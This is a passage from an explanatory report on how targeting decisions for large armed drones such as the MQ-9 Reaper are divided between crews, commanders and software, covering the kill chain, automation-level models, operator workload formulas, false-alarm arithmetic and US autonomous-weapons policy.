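# Human and machine roles in the targeting decisions of large armed drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper

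## The aircraft, the people who operate it and the steps of a strike

A large armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft, about the size of a small crewed aeroplane, that carries missiles or bombs and needs a runway. People on the ground fly it, often from another continent, and people also identify its targets, approve its attacks and release its weapons. The best-known example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, in service since 2007. The US Air Force uses it mainly to gather intelligence and secondarily to attack.

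Software already does some of this work. A Reaper can land on autopilot, and its missiles steer themselves onto a laser spot. Engineers are now automating parts of the search for targets and testing setups in which one pilot controls several aircraft. These changes affect different jobs, so the answer to whether a person still "decides" on a strike may differ from one job to the next.

### The aircraft

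The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, a fact sheet from January 2025, lists a wingspan of 20.1 metres, a length of 11 metres and a maximum take-off weight of 4,760 kilograms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* gives the aircraft's endurance as 27 hours, or 34 for the extended-range version. Endurance matters more than size for targeting because it lets a crew watch one house or truck for most of a day before anyone has to make a decision.

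A turret on the aircraft holds infrared and daylight cameras and a laser, which measures distance and marks targets. The Reaper also carries a synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. Its weapons include up to eight Hellfire missiles and several types of guided bomb. A laser-guided weapon homes in on laser light reflected from the target, so somebody must keep the laser on the target until impact. A GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates that the crew loads before release. Some of the bombs can use both methods.

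The US Air Force's Reaper fleet is shrinking. Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*, reports that it had about 135 aircraft in mid-May 2026, less than half the number in fiscal year 2022, and that the production line has closed. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists 24 Reapers among the reported American losses in that year's war with Iran. *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that a general told senators in May the fleet was still meeting its commitment of 56 "combat lines", or round-the-clock patrols. The planned successor is the Massed Modular Aircraft. Novelly (2026), in *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*, gives a target price of $10 million for the airframe, excluding sensors and other systems.

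The Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, also makes the comparable MQ-9B SkyGuardian and Gray Eagle 25M (*Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*). The Air Force's Reaper is the MQ-9A, though some publications label it MQ-9B. Turkey's Akıncı and China's Wing Loong II belong to the same broad class.

### The people

Two people sit at the controls. The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator, an enlisted airman, points the cameras and holds the laser on the target. MOS Roadmap's *1U051*, a copy of the Air Force job description, also lists the sensor operator's duties as telling valid targets from invalid ones, taking down the attack briefing and making the first assessment of the damage.

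A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, works with the crew but does not operate the controls. The coordinator talks to the unit that the drone is supporting and passes on information about threats, weather and terrain. Video analysts watch the live feed from another site. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes them as able to tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. This description is not independent, since the base's own units fly the aircraft, and it includes no error rate.

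The aircraft is uncrewed, but operating it takes many people. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators at mission control for one 24-hour patrol, plus 30 people working on the video and 12 on signals intelligence.

Several people outside the crew can shape or stop an attack. If friendly troops are nearby, a joint terminal attack controller, a service member trained to direct air strikes, normally tells the aircraft what to hit and when it may fire. Airmen quoted in Creech Air Force Base's *Cleared hot* say this process is the same for every type of aircraft. *Manes Declaration Exhibits* (Manes, 2010) lends this some support by reproducing a letter in which a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones identically to those fired by other aircraft.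 Legal advisers help draft the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fight, and are in contact with the crew during operations, but a commander makes the decision.

That commander is the strike authority, and the holder varies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates planned targets from those that emerge during the day. For a target on the daily schedule of missions, the authority to attack normally passes to whoever operates the weapon. For one that emerges during the day, the joint force commander may delegate authority to the commander of the air forces, who may delegate it again to a senior officer in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the day's flying. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. A commander can also give the authority to the aircrew, with conditions they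 must meet before releasing a weapon.

### Control by satellite

For most of its history, the Reaper has needed two crews. One crew, at an airfield near the operation, launched the aircraft over a direct radio link and then handed it to the second, typically in the United States, which flew the mission by satellite. The Air Force calls this remote split operations. Munguia explains in *SLR* that crews used the direct link for manual take-offs and landings because the satellite signal lagged too much.

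Much of the lag comes from the distance the signal travels. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal travelling up and back down at the speed of light takes roughly a quarter of a second. Ground networks and processing add to that. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, a range that goes back to a 2005 Dutch report. The delay affects the crew twice, when the picture comes down and when a command goes up. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour, about 14 metres a second, is already 3.5 to 14 metres beyond where the screen shows it. By the time the aircraft receives a correction, the gap is 7 to 28 metres.

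Thirtyacre measured the effect of such delay on 29 fighter pilots, who flew 348 simulated dogfights with different delays, and scored their final positions from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). In the high-speed fights, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 points because pilots overshot and then corrected too late. The same mechanism applies to a Reaper strike, but the 0.4-point figure does not, since a dogfight is much harder on the pilot than circling above a road. Engineers prefer to give fast, continuous control to a computer on the aircraft to avoid these late corrections.

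Automatic take-off and landing allows a distant crew to handle the whole flight by satellite. Munguia reports that the wing at Creech intends eventually to stop manual take-offs and landings. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) already describes a US-based crew controlling the entire mission as the main way of operating. Satellites in low orbit should also shorten the lag between crew and aircraft. In a statement published by the National Guard, the manager of one test programme put the reduction at a factor of ten.

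None of this has much effect on the speed of the decision to attack. The airmen at Creech say it takes anywhere from a few minutes to several hours to go from identifying a target to striking it, so a second of signal delay barely changes how long a commander has to think. The delay does affect how well a crew can keep a laser on a moving truck.

### One strike, step by step

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The formal name for this sequence is dynamic targeting, and the colloquial name is the kill chain. It belongs to the fifth phase of the joint targeting cycle, a larger process that runs from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. "Targeting cycle" can also loosely mean the six steps alone. The following example is invented, but the procedure comes from the Air Force doctrine and from the Joint Chiefs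 of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services.

Suppose a Reaper is watching a road because intelligence staff believe an armed group moves rockets along it at night. At dusk two men load long objects into a white pick-up truck outside a walled compound and drive off.

This is the *find* step. A person noticed the truck while the autopilot held the aircraft in its orbit. The crew reports the truck as what doctrine calls an emerging target, meaning something that deserves a closer look. Officers at the air operations centre then use the commander's priorities to decide whether to treat it as a potential target, keep watching, pass it to the planners who prepare attacks days ahead, or drop it. If it turns out to be something protected, they can enter it on the no-strike list. At this point they have only a video picture, the location and an intelligence report about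 the road.

To *fix* the target is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The sensor operator zooms in, the analysts study the same video, and the intelligence coordinator asks whether anyone has other reports on the compound. People identify the target, while a laser rangefinder measures the distance from which the system can work out its coordinates. Doctrine requires this step to produce positive identification, which in ordinary military use means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it more technically, as an identification drawn from the target's observed characteristics, and list methods ranging from visual recognition to electronic signals and automatic friend-or-foe systems.

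Most of those methods suit a tank or a warship, but a pick-up looks the same on an infrared camera whether it is carrying rockets or irrigation pipe. The crew and analysts therefore have to rely on the behaviour of the men and on what other sources report about them. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of that evidence, including the credibility of the sources and the methods behind it. If the crew and analysts cannot reach reasonable certainty, the strike should stop here.

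The crew must also *track* the truck from the moment of the fix until someone has judged the result of the attack. The sensor operator does this with help from the aircraft's tracking systems. If the truck goes into a covered market and three white pick-ups come out, the crew has lost the track. Under doctrine, everyone must then return to the fix step, and perhaps to the beginning.

Tracks can also weaken at the ground station, because the flight outlasts the crew's shift. Aviation Today (2017) describes how crews change over in the middle of a mission. The outgoing shift gives a briefing, then the sensor operator swaps first and the pilot second. When a Reaper has to return to base, another one takes over the watch. The people who finally fire may never have seen the men load the truck, and may know about the rockets only from a colleague.

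The formal decision comes in the *target* step, which the U.S. Air Force warns can take the longest. Staff at the operations centre check that the attack serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. They compare weapons, prepare options and check the target against the no-strike list, a database of protected places. The released version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *CJCSI 3160.01B*, dated December 2015, requires this no-strike check for every target that emerges during operations. Hospitals, schools, places of worship and refugee camps are in the most protected category, while homes and markets are in a second.

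Software can show the list as a layer on the map, which makes the check quick. But the automated part covers only facilities with fixed coordinates, so it can warn that the truck has parked beside a clinic but can't show that the passengers are farmers.

The same staff estimate the harm to civilians. According to Defense Daily, planners examine the likely effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage. For the pick-up, they might recommend a smaller warhead or waiting until the truck has left the village. The current version of the method is classified, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Collateral Damage Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the military still teaches it to a common standard. The commander needs the estimate to apply the legal test of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the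 military advantage. Some commanders have also worked under a fixed ceiling on expected civilian deaths, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which Defense Daily describes as a limit on officers in the field who wanted to approve an air strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that with such a number, commanders at least have to discuss how many deaths they will accept.

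The estimate of civilian harm depends on the fix step because it counts only civilians near the target. If the crew mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the estimate leaves that person out and understates the expected harm. A commander who reads "no civilians expected" is therefore relying on the crew's identification of the target as well as on the damage method.

The strike authority reviews that estimate, the coordinates, the legal advice and the crew's account, then approves the strike, refuses it or asks for more information. The power to refuse makes this the clearest point in the six steps at which a strike can be stopped.

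In the *engage* step, the crew must receive and understand the order. A ground controller, if involved, reads out a standard target briefing and gives clearance to fire. Doctrine calls for a last confirmation that the target is hostile, and identification continues during the attack in case something changes. The pilot then releases the weapon, which for a moving truck would probably be a Hellfire missile. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the truck while the missile steers itself to the spot. Until release, the pilot, the controller or the commander can call off the attack, and a sensor operator who sees a child climb into the truck can speak up. For a few seconds after release, the sensor operator can still divert the missile by moving the laser to empty ground. A GPS-guided bomb cannot be diverted this way because it steers to stored coordinates.

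Finally, the crew and analysts *assess* the result, mostly by looking at it. The sensor operator reports whether the weapon hit and what damage is visible, and the commander may authorise a second attack after a confirmed miss. This first assessment concerns physical damage, so if the missile hit the truck squarely but the men in it were farmers, the crew can still report a success. Finding the error takes a later inquiry with other evidence.

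An armed drone can compress these steps because it carries both the cameras and the missiles. The Joint Chiefs note that it may complete the find and fix steps almost simultaneously and go through targeting and engagement with much less coordination. That is a large part of its military appeal, but according to Air Force doctrine, compressing the steps also increases risk because staff have less time for detailed checks. Those checks include most of the points at which someone could stop the attack on the pick-up.

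### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation usually classify systems by the person's role in the machine's decisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the standard definitions. With a human *in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves the action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance.

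Hobbs and Li count a person as in the loop only if that person knows the state of the system and has time to evaluate the proposed action, conditions that people often leave out. By that standard, an officer with four seconds to press "approve" on an unfamiliar target is not in the loop.

The terms apply to individual actions, so a single Reaper flight can fall under all three. During an automatic landing, the autopilot flies while the crew watches and can intervene at once, which puts them on the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that the system still requires a human crew for flight safety. If the satellite link fails and the autopilot follows a stored route, the crew is out of the loop until the link returns.

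A Reaper releases a weapon only when a person commands it, regardless of what the autopilot is doing, so the human is in the loop for this action. After release, the category depends on the weapon. The sensor operator still controls where a laser-guided missile lands. People choose the target of a GPS-guided bomb, but nobody controls the bomb once it is released. US policy uses separate categories for weapons, based on who selects the target.

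Searching is the hardest step to classify. In the example, people searched the video themselves, without suggestions from software. Software could instead scan the road, mark the white pick-up and leave forty other vehicles unmarked. If the sensor operator can see all forty-one and overrule the software, the search has a human on the loop. If the screen shows only the pick-up, the software has ruled out forty vehicles and nobody can review those decisions. The strike as a whole would still be described as having a human in the loop, because the strike authority must approve the attack and the pilot must release the missile.

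## Models for dividing decisions between operators and machines

Terms such as "human in the loop" do not cover filtering that happens before anyone approves an attack. Automation researchers have more detailed models. Some describe how much of a job the machine does, and at which stage. Others address how well a person who has only been watching can take over, or how many aircraft one operator can supervise. Researchers did not develop these models for the Reaper, so applying them to it requires some interpretation.

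### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Like Reaper crews, these operators saw their work only through sensors, and the link could be slow and noisy. One remedy was to let a computer at the vehicle's end of the link handle short stretches of work while the person set goals and watched, which engineers call supervisory control.

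Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels, or ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table gives the levels roughly as later writers state them. The examples are invented and use the road from the previous section, with its white pick-up and forty other vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The crew searches the video unaided |
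| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists all 41 vehicles |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists five pick-ups |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Marks the white pick-up |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | Attacks after someone presses "approve" |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Attacks after 30 seconds unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Attacks and reports the attack |
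| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Attacks; the crew has to query the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | Attacks and reports only unusual results |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Attacks, with no report and no way to stop it |

At levels 1 to 5 the operator is in the loop, and at level 6 on the loop. From level 7 up, the operator learns of the attack afterwards, if at all. If the operator is distracted, has lost the video or can't decide, the attack goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

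From level 3 upwards the computer discards options, but the scale does not distinguish a screen that still shows the discarded vehicles from one that hides them. The machine can also often take on more work without reducing the person's role, although a single scale implies otherwise. For example, software that keeps the camera steady on a moving truck frees the sensor operator to study who is in it, which probably increases the operator's influence on the strike.

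The largest limitation of these models is that each level of automation describes one decision. A Reaper flight involves hundreds, so assigning the aircraft a single level makes little sense.

### Four stages, applied to a strike

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

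On a Reaper, the information-gathering stage is partly automated. The autopilot holds the orbit and the turret stabilises the picture, but the sensor operator chooses where to look. A more automated version would steer the camera along a road by itself.

At the analysis stage, a computer calculates coordinates from the laser range, and people judge whether the long objects in the truck are rockets. Detection software would change this stage more than any other, by marking the truck and attaching a probability to it.

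People decide whether to attack. Software can assist by checking the no-strike list, and it could go further by ranking targets or recommending a weapon. The software is a decision aid as long as a person makes the choice.

Action is already heavily automated, since the missile steers itself after release. Few people find this troubling, because someone has already chosen the target.

The Reaper has high automation at the last stage and low automation at the two middle stages. Current work aims mainly to automate more of the analysis, which can influence the decision without formally changing who makes it. For example, a commander with strike authority might be shown a still image of a pick-up labelled "weapons, 94%". The commander could still refuse the strike, but would have nothing to judge by except the software's conclusion.

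Each of the six steps of the targeting cycle contains all four stages. In the tracking step, for example, suppose the crew is following a truck that enters a covered market, and three white pick-ups come out. The crew or a machine has to collect the video, compare the three trucks with the one that went in, pick one and turn the camera to follow it. An automatic tracker may do all of this many times a second, without anyone approving each result. If it picks the wrong truck and the crew doesn't notice, the target of the attack changes without anyone deciding to change it.

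The model's main weakness is that it predicts performance poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of complex industrial processes, report that over twenty years human factors models "have shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes". They also argue that the field should move away from constrained, artificial tasks. Drone crews differ from control-room crews, but the objection seems fair here too. The four stages are useful for describing where software enters a strike, but a buyer cannot use them to predict whether a crew will make fewer mistakes with the new software.

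### Teaming

A person who approves can only answer yes or no, and one who supervises can only step in. In human-machine teaming, people and software share a task and adjust to each other's work, so information has to flow both ways throughout.

Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, work on groups of small drones for emergency response. They use a list of eight teaming factors that they adapted from earlier research:

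- Observability: each side's progress is visible to the other.
- Predictability: the machine's next steps are visible before it takes them.
- Directing attention: warnings bring critical problems to the person's notice.
- Solution exploration: both sides can work through alternatives.
- Adaptability: the plan, and the way the two interact, can change with the situation.
- Directability: the person can redirect the machine's activities and priorities.
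- Calibrated trust: the display indicates how reliable the machine is in the current conditions.
- Common ground: both sides work from the same assumptions and intentions.

In the example of the pick-up on the road, the software might mark the truck, show that the long objects triggered the mark, and display low confidence. The sensor operator might then enter a note that the same men carried irrigation pipe the day before. The software would lower the truck's ranking and propose moving the camera to a second compound, but the operator might refuse in order to watch the first for another minute. If the operator's responses began to slow, the software would hold back its minor alerts.

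Such an arrangement can fail in a way that a simple approval button cannot, because the person and the machine may work against each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues compare this to a tug-of-war and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, an automatic system wrongly registered that the nose was too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots tried to raise it. A similar conflict could occur during a drone strike if a child appeared and the sensor operator tried to move the laser to empty ground, but an automatic tracker pulled it back to the targeted truck. Because the missile would have only a few seconds left to fly, the designers must decide beforehand which command takes priority.

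Human-machine teaming also requires an understanding of each partner's limits. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared mental model with two parts, one covering the task and one covering who does what. Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* includes a "model of teammate" among the requirements of teaming, along with shifting tasks between the partners and coordinating their actions. A sensor operator who knows that the software recognises pick-ups well and cargo badly has a more useful model of it than one who knows only that it is "95% accurate".

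Researchers disagree about how much autonomy the machine has in human-machine teaming. Chen and colleagues rate it as low to medium, and reserve "high" for a related category, human-autonomy teaming. Cleland-Huang and colleagues expect the machine to be capable of operating fully autonomously. An air force that announces a "teaming" programme has therefore said little about who approves an attack. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory, says that military AI has to be reliable across many kinds of mission and also work well with people.

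### Why people who only watch take over badly

Mica Endsley, who chaired that committee and was previously the US Air Force's chief scientist, is best known for her work on situation awareness, which consists of noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator watching the pick-up would see two men load it, understand that they may be fighters, and expect them to reach the village in ten minutes.

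Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an "automation conundrum". As engineers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they must. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

People are poor at watching for rare events, and they check a system less once they trust it. They also process information less actively when they only receive it than when they have to use it. Automation may also remove feedback, such as the small corrections that let a pilot notice a change in the wind. Manual skill fades with long disuse.

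For example, a Reaper's software might search a road without trouble for six hours, then flag a truck outside a compound at two in the morning. The sensor operator can take control of the camera in a second, but understanding the scene is harder. An operator who had been searching all evening might remember that the same truck brought children home at dusk, while one who had been monitoring the software may have seen the same pictures and retained nothing. As the truck drives away, the monitoring operator has to rebuild that history from recordings and colleagues.

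One proposed remedy is to keep people doing part of the work. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested different divisions of labour in a simulated control task and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, operators benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, operators who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse.

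A tired person staring at an empty road for hours also misses things. Software that misses fewer may still save lives on balance, even if the occasional handover goes badly, so the handover problem alone does not show that crews should search by hand. Endsley's conundrum concerns what happens at the handover. Comparing the two risks also requires knowing how often the software fails and how much harm each failure does, which the theory does not cover.

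### Control needs time and information as well as a veto

A right to veto is a weak test of control if awareness can fade while a person formally remains in charge. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) sets a more demanding test, under which people must make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values such as life or privacy. The system must also give them enough time, information and awareness of the situation, much as Hobbs and Li require for a person in the loop.

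Suppose a level 6 system gives the operator 30 seconds to veto a strike, and a proper check of one target takes 25 seconds. A single operator can just manage one drone. If two drones start their countdowns together, the operator finishes the first check with five seconds left for the second. The operator could still veto the second strike, but would be guessing.

When such a guess is wrong, the operator tends to get the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss this as a "moral crumple zone", in which a person who never had real control becomes the scapegoat for a design fault. Their example is a car that hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver without warning.

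The paper also distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. A commander who rules out any attack inside a village uses prior control, with time to think and take advice but no knowledge of what conditions will be when an attack is considered. A sensor operator who stops an attack because a child has appeared uses real-time control, with the latest information but almost no time. The paper recommends settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

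It is hard to tell when a machine has stopped carrying out a human decision and started making its own. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose is carrying out a decision. An unmanned boat with orders to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat has much more room for interpretation. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular kind of ship falls somewhere between the two. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and leave these cases to expert judgement.

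They class the armed drones that the United States used after the September 11 attacks as tools, because those aircraft acted only on a remote operator's instructions. That puts the traditional Reaper outside most of the dispute about autonomous weapons. Detection software complicates this. They give the example of a system that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, which could lead people further down the chain to use force. Their definition excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read strictly, it would forbid a filter that shows one pick-up and hides forty vehicles, even if a commander approved every strike.

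The definition might also forbid any useful decision aid, since all of them influence the outcome. A workable version would probably have to be based on whether the person can see and challenge that influence. The definition also sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for a decision, so it is easier to use it to rule out a hopeless arrangement than to certify a good one.

### How many aircraft one person can manage

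An operator who controls several aircraft has less time for each. Armed forces want this arrangement because crews are expensive. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, takes at least one operator per military drone as the baseline. It proposes that people stop piloting continuously and instead set the mission's intent, handle exceptions and authorise actions.

Robotics researchers estimate the possible number of vehicles with a quantity called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot's performance declines after its user stops attending to it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go before performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to restore it. The formula is:

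**fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

The "plus one" is the vehicle the operator is attending to now. The division gives the number of other vehicles the operator can serve before that one needs help again.

Suppose each drone in transit can fly for 20 minutes without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 5 minutes of it. Fan-out, the number of aircraft the crew can handle, is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or five. During an attack the crew cannot look away, so neglect time is zero and fan-out is one, however long the interaction lasts.

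The number of drones one operator can handle can change during a flight. An operator who gives each of five aircraft 5 minutes in turn has no spare time. If one finds a target at the start of its turn and needs continuous attention, the other four become due for help after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, so a 20-minute engagement leaves all four waiting. An air force that plans for one pilot and five drones therefore needs a second crew ready to take over either the attack or the other aircraft.

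At the maximum of five aircraft, the operator also has no slack, because spending 5 minutes on each fills the entire 25-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier findings that performance drops markedly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to 70% would reduce the maximum to three aircraft.

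Cummings and Mitchell's own objection is that the formula omits waiting. One drone may need help while the operator is busy with another, so it joins a queue. Or the operator may not realise that it needs help. They add both delays to the denominator:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If the drones in the example wait an average of 5 minutes, the result is 20 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1, or three aircraft instead of five.

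To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones. They tested four versions of the planning software. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. As a rough illustration, a 36% cut would reduce the five transit aircraft to three, and a 67% cut would reduce them to one.

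Operators who had not noticed a problem accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. When the software recommended ways to relieve future workload, people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. These results fit Endsley's account of lost awareness, but the percentages are rough because only three people used each version and none had operated a real drone. Later experiments on one operator and several aircraft give better measurements of capacity.

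Neglect time is the most doubtful quantity in the formula because it depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A Reaper in a stable orbit may be safe to ignore for 20 minutes if the standard is staying in the air. If the standard is noticing two men load a truck, and the loading takes perhaps a minute, neglect time is less than a minute unless software watches reliably in the operator's place. Olsen and Goodrich similarly point out that a robot that moves more slowly can go longer without attention but may get less done.

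People's habits also affect the number. An operator who distrusts the software checks it early, which shortens the measured neglect time. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older formulas are too optimistic because they mix what the robot can do with how the person distributes attention. Perkins separates the two, and in three experiments the revised model predicted fan-out more accurately. Commanding robots as groups allowed larger teams but gave the operator a poorer view of each robot and less control over it. That may be acceptable for searching a wide area, but in a strike the crew needs the view of the individual aircraft most.

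The simple ratio remains popular for early planning. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, express it as activity time divided by interaction time. This gives the same answer as the first formula when activity time includes the interaction, since 25 ÷ 5 is also five. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, uses this form. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the formula suggested a fleet of roughly ten, which implies interactions of about 26 seconds. The researchers then tested fleets of five, ten and fifteen. The formula fits inspection drones fairly well because they are identical and largely independent. Two Reapers following cars that left the same compound are not independent, because what one crew learns may change the meaning of what the other sees.

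### Why most alarms can be false

Fan-out measures the operator's attention but not the accuracy of their judgements. For software that flags targets, simple probability gives a first idea of accuracy. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose that 1 object in 100 is a target, and that the software flags 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. The chance that a flagged object is a target is then about 16%, though many people would guess that it is almost certainly one.

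Among 20,000 objects, 200 are targets and 19,800 are harmless. The software flags 190 of the targets and 990 (5%) of the harmless objects. Only 190 of the 1,180 flags are correct, because the low error rate applies to so many harmless objects.

The next case adds a person who reviews each flagged object and accepts 90% of the real targets and 10% of the other objects. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, 171 targets and 99 other objects get through, so about 63% of accepted objects are targets. If the reviewer simply accepts all 1,180 flags, that share stays at 16%. The table also includes a reviewer who properly checks a random half of the flags and accepts the rest.

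| Stage | Targets | Other objects | Share that are targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All objects | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
| Flagged by the software | 190 | 990 | 16% |
| Accepted by a reviewer who copies | 190 | 990 | 16% |
| Accepted by a reviewer who checks half | about 181 | about 545 | 25% |
| Accepted by an independent reviewer | 171 | 99 | 63% |

Checking half of the flags gives much less than half of the benefit, because so many errors get through in the unchecked half. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can test how often real reviewers copy the machine's flags without checking them.

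A second independent reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share to about 94%. This is the best argument for involving many people in a strike, but it holds only if they bring separate evidence or judgement. An analyst, a sensor operator and a commander who all watch the same infrared video may all mistake the same pipe for a rocket, and a box that the software has drawn around the truck could sway all three in the same direction. A report from someone who has seen the truck up close would count for more than a fourth person watching the video.

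The reliability of the software's flags also depends on where the crew searches. If intelligence narrows the search to a place where 1 object in 10 is a target, a flag from the same software is correct about 68% of the time before anyone reviews it. A detection rate from a manufacturer's test is therefore a poor guide to reliability over a particular road. The commander also needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common targets are there, though in a war nobody may know how common they are.

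The calculation gives every error equal weight. Of the 200 targets, the independent reviewer leaves 29 unattacked, and some of these may go on to kill people, while the 99 wrongly accepted objects may include families in cars. The calculation also treats being a target as something a camera could in principle detect, but two trucks can look identical when only one is a lawful target, as with the rockets and the irrigation pipe.

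## What government rules and purchase requirements ask of the operator

Government rules can settle some questions the models leave open, such as which choices a machine may make and who must check it first. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest known public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

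The directive permits weapons that pick their own targets if senior officials approve them, and it exempts some of those weapons from that approval. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though officials sometimes describe it that way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), for example, a Pentagon official cites it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

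### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the system selects the target. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for possible targets, identify them, point them out to the operator, track them, time the shot and steer the weapon in. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive then calls it an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system.

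*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. But "fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target beforehand, even though the operator has no further part after launch. Some of these missiles lock on only in flight. For them, the directive relies on crews following procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target, so a missile could hit the wrong target and still count as semi-autonomous.

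If a commander approves an attack on the white pick-up and the two cars travelling with it, those vehicles are a specific target group. A weapon sent to find any pick-up carrying rockets on this road would be autonomous, because that description covers a class of target.

The distinction is less clear once the targets move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for each tank or whether a person has to select again. The directive's closest answer is a general rule that a weapon must stop, or get more input from an operator, if it cannot finish within the intended time, area and other limits. Whoever sets those limits therefore also decides how long a scattered formation counts as one target.

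### Three strikes under the directive

A Reaper crew fires a laser-guided missile at the pick-up. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. The exclusion makes sense here because the missile follows the sensor operator's laser, and the operator can still divert it in flight.

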